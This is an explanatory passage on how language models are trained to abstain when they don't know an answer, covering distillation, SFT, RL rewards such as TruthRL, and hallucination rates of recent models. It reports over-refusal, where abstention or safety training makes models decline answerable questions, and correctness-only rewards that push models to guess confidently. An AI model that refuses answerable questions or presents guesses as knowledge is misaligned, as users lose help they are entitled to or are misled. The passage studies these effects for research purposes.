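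Copying abstentions from another model is even less reliable. For example, a student model might be able to answer 50 of 100 questions and its teacher 70. If the two models' knowledge is unrelated, the teacher will answer about 35 of the questions the student can answer and 35 of those it can't. The student is then trained on answers to about 70 percent of the questions in each group, so it learns nothing about when to abstain, as with random labels.

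Real teacher and student models share more knowledge, since both are likely to know facts that appear often on the internet. Suppose the teacher can answer 45 of the 50 questions the student knows and 25 of the 50 it doesn't. The teacher's labels still train the student to guess on 25 questions it can't answer and to say it doesn't know on five that it can. But the labels may be of some use, because what the teacher doesn't know may be obscure enough that the student is unlikely to know it either. Testing the student directly takes more work but avoids both kinds of false label.

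According to Goldberg, if nobody tests the model, a developer is left with using SFT to teach rules such as "never answer questions about people", which he calls a very weak proxy for abstaining when the answer is unknown. A model that follows this rule avoids mistakes about little-known painters but also withholds Einstein's birthday.

### How models come to abstain too often or only on request

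A model abstains too often if answering the questions it declines would have earned points on average, which depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues provide data on this trade-off from four models, without further training. They had each model answer a SimpleQA question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. The table gives results before and after this check. The error rates are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to about a percentage point.

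| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61% | 28 → 9% | 1 → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42% | 44 → 14% | 7 → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36% | 47 → 15% | 4 → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34% | 30 → 20% | 33 → 46% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for all four models. For GPT-5 it removed 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of a point. For Gemini 3 Pro it removed 19 wrong answers and ten right ones, so the penalty has to be more than about half a point. The check lowered plain accuracy for all four models.

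Abstention training can also teach a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer. Each factual answer appears in only a handful of demonstrations, while "I don't know" may appear in thousands and fits almost any question. If the model can't reliably distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't, it can lower its loss by making the phrase more likely everywhere. Training only on refusals of harmful requests causes a similar problem, over-refusal. The natural way to offset excessive abstention is to include answers to questions the model does know.

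The two kinds of refusal can also interfere with each other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models from three families to decline questions they could not answer and requests that were unsafe, one after the other. Training on safety first produced high rates of safety refusal but substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct factual answers. In the opposite order, the models learned both behaviors and kept their abilities. The researchers suspect that safety training suppresses answers in general when knowledge training follows it. They tried both orders to find a suitable model for studying how refusals work internally, so the comparison is useful as a warning but does not fully explain the cause.

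A model can also learn to abstain in response to the wrong cue. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and the other half did not. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to abstain in response to the instruction rather than the question. The researchers recommend that developers put such an instruction in the system prompt. This is sensible when the developer controls the prompt, but it doesn't teach the model to abstain on its own.

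### Rewards that separate ignorance from error

RL appears well suited to teaching abstention because the grader always scores the current model's own answers, which show what it can do. But Goldberg points out that a model that never outputs "I don't know" at the start of RL cannot be rewarded for it. If the phrase has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it will appear in fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight rollouts. If a little SFT first raises the probability to 5 percent, it will appear in about a third of the groups. Goldberg suggests starting with some demonstrations of abstention and continuing with RL. He proposes a very high reward for correct answers, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors, but warns that the balance is hard to get right and that the model may still abstain too much.

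*TruthRL* (2025) tests such a reward with GRPO, which compares each rollout with the average of its group. One version of the training rewards only correctness, so an abstention scores the same as an error. The other gives an abstention 0 and an error −1. The table illustrates the difference with invented groups of eight rollouts. It assumes that a correct answer scores 1 in both versions and that everything else scores 0 in the first. It shows each reply's score after subtracting the group's mean, without GRPO's further division by the standard deviation.

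| Rollouts in the group | Correctness only: correct / abstain / wrong | Three levels: correct / abstain / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 correct, 2 abstain, 6 wrong | – / 0 / 0 | – / +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 2 correct, 2 abstain, 4 wrong | +0.75 / −0.25 / −0.25 | +1.25 / +0.25 / −0.75 |
| 4 correct, 2 abstain, 2 wrong | +0.50 / −0.50 / −0.50 | +0.75 / −0.25 / −1.25 |

With the correctness reward, an abstention never scores above the group's average. If the model can't answer the question at all, it learns nothing from the group, and if it sometimes can, training makes abstention less likely. With the three-level reward, training makes abstention more likely when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, and less likely when the reverse is true. This matches the earlier scoring rule with a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50 percent.

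The experiments in *TruthRL* agree with this pattern. The correctness reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-level reward kept it at a meaningful level. Under the three-level reward, abstention declined during training in groups that contained both an abstention and a correct answer. This is desirable because a model that sometimes finds the answer should learn to give it.

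Reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards only correctness can make a model worse at admitting ignorance. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found this using a new dataset of math problems that look ordinary but have no answer, for instance because a necessary quantity is missing. Standard RL made models more likely to confidently answer such problems. When unanswerable problems made up 10 percent of the training data, the models learned to recognize them and lost little accuracy on the others. A share of 50 percent could reduce accuracy on answerable problems.

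The training data in that case lacked a type of example, as it did with instruction conflicts. A problem that lacks a necessary quantity is unanswerable for every model, so a developer can label it once and could use the same labels in SFT. Questions about obscure birthdays are harder to label, because the developer has to test each model to find out whether it should answer. The researchers report that the mixed training helped models reason about uncertainty and recognize the limits of their knowledge, but success on problems with missing information is only indirect evidence that models can recognize which facts they have forgotten or never learned.

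In a long answer such as a biography, a model can avoid false claims by leaving out doubtful details, but rewarding accuracy alone encourages it to leave out too much. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* tested several penalties to counter this. Directly penalizing answers with few claims could make the model wordier and less accurate late in training. Two other penalties, one based on a language model's judgment and one on win rates in comparisons, led to more stable training and shorter answers.

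RL thus has two practical advantages over SFT on labels from a single test. It tests the model continually, and its reward sets an explicit penalty for errors. Developers can approximate both in SFT by retesting the model after each round of training and using a threshold to choose new labels.

### How often recent systems still guess

Developers of leading chatbots add preference training and RL after SFT, so the chatbots' error rates indicate how much of the problem remains. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested models released in 2025. Without the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on almost 100 percent of the questions it did not answer correctly. The share was about 92 percent for Grok 4, 86 percent for GPT-5 and 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

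All four models scored higher when the prompt stated a penalty of 1 than when it left the penalty out, and GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question. Unless they also used the consistency check, all four scored below zero with stated penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have done.

The website Live in the Future gives results for models released in 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The website lists rates of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of all questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37 percent and abstained or answered only partly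 on about 6 percent.

These figures are second-hand and should be read with caution. The website divides 86 by 57 to conclude that GPT-5.5 gives 1.51 false answers for every correct one, but a model that is right 57 percent of the time can't give more than 0.75. It also lists an accuracy of about 57 percent for the other two models, which may be a copying error, because their scores on a separate index of general ability are the same number. The hallucination rates don't depend on that accuracy figure. If they are right, models of similar general ability still differ greatly in how often they admit ignorance. Comparing these rates with the SimpleQA figures would not measure progress, because the questions are different.

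Nobody can attribute these rates, or other results from finished products, to one stage of training, because the systems differ in their base models, demonstrations, preferences and rewards. The prompt can outweigh all of these. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions, but answered almost all of them when the prompt asked for its best guess.
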